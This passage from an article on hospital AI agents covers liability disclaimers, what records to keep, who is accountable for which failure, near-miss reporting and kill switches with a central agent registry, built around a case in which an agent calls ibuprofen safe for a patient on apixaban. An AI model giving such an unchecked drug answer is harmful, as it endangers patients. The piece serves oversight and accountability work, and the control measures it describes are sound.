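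Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that Doctronic's terms of service for consumers disclaim liability for its system, leaving it unclear who is accountable for errors. Courts may not enforce such terms. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a release from liability for future negligence that a hospital had required from an incoming patient. Courts in many other states are also wary of such releases, but it isn't settled how they would treat one used by a website that renews prescriptions.

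### What to record, and who can stop the agent

To find out why the patient got the wrong answer, a hospital needs more than a copy of the reply. It should keep:

- her message and the exact reply, with times and the name shown as the sender
- the chart data that the agent requested and what came back
- the versions of the model, its instructions and any local rules
- the result of each automated check
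- who reviewed the reply, what they saw, how long they had it open and what they changed
- any correction, and attempts to reach her.

The hospital has to save these when the agent acts. Asking the model the same question a month later may produce a different answer, and the medication list may have changed by then. With a full record, investigators could distinguish failures that look identical to the patient:

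| What the record shows | Probable cause | Who has to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never got the medication list | A failed connection or wrong permissions | The vendor or the hospital's technical staff |
| The list lacked apixaban, which an outside cardiologist prescribed | An incomplete chart | The hospital, if the agent didn't have to ask about other medicines |
| The list included apixaban, but the agent called ibuprofen safe | A model error | The vendor, and whoever at the hospital approved this use |
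| A check flagged the interaction, but a clinician sent the reply | A failed review | The clinician and the employer |
| The check stopped working after an update | An untested change | Whoever made or accepted the update |

CHAI's July guide to agents (CHAI, 2026) recommends clearly marking which data points an agent added or changed in the EHR, and having an identified person vouch for the agent's output before it enters the record. CHAI's testing framework, *Agentic AI*, suggests comparing the steps an agent planned with a set of acceptable plans. For the ibuprofen question, any acceptable plan would include reading the medication list before answering.

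Staff should file a report even if the patient checks with a pharmacist and never takes a tablet. A Duke-Margolis white paper on clinical AI (2026) gives the usual definition of a patient safety event, which includes acts and omissions that could have caused harm. Reporting near-misses lets the hospital fix the agent before a patient is harmed.

Someone also needs the authority to stop the agent at once. The AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) argues that an oversight body that can't say no isn't governing, and Chambers says that AI councils need the power to retire tools as well as give advice. But a council that meets monthly is too slow to deal with a dangerous message sent on a Saturday night. UCHealth has an immediate kill switch, according to Becker's. Any nurse, pharmacist or physician who sees a dangerous message should be able to reach an on-call person who can use such a switch without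 asking the vendor or an executive. The council can then decide when the agent restarts.

The switch should be selective, so that staff can stop answers about medicines without canceling everyone's bookings. Staff can also turn off only the agents that the hospital knows about. CHAI reports that at one health system, agents built with its approved low-code tools outnumbered uses that had passed formal review by about three to one. Each agent therefore needs an entry in a central list, with a named owner and instructions for turning it off.

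When staff stop the agent, patients will keep writing to it. The hospital needs people ready to take over those messages. It also needs someone to search the log for every other patient on a blood thinner who asked about painkillers.
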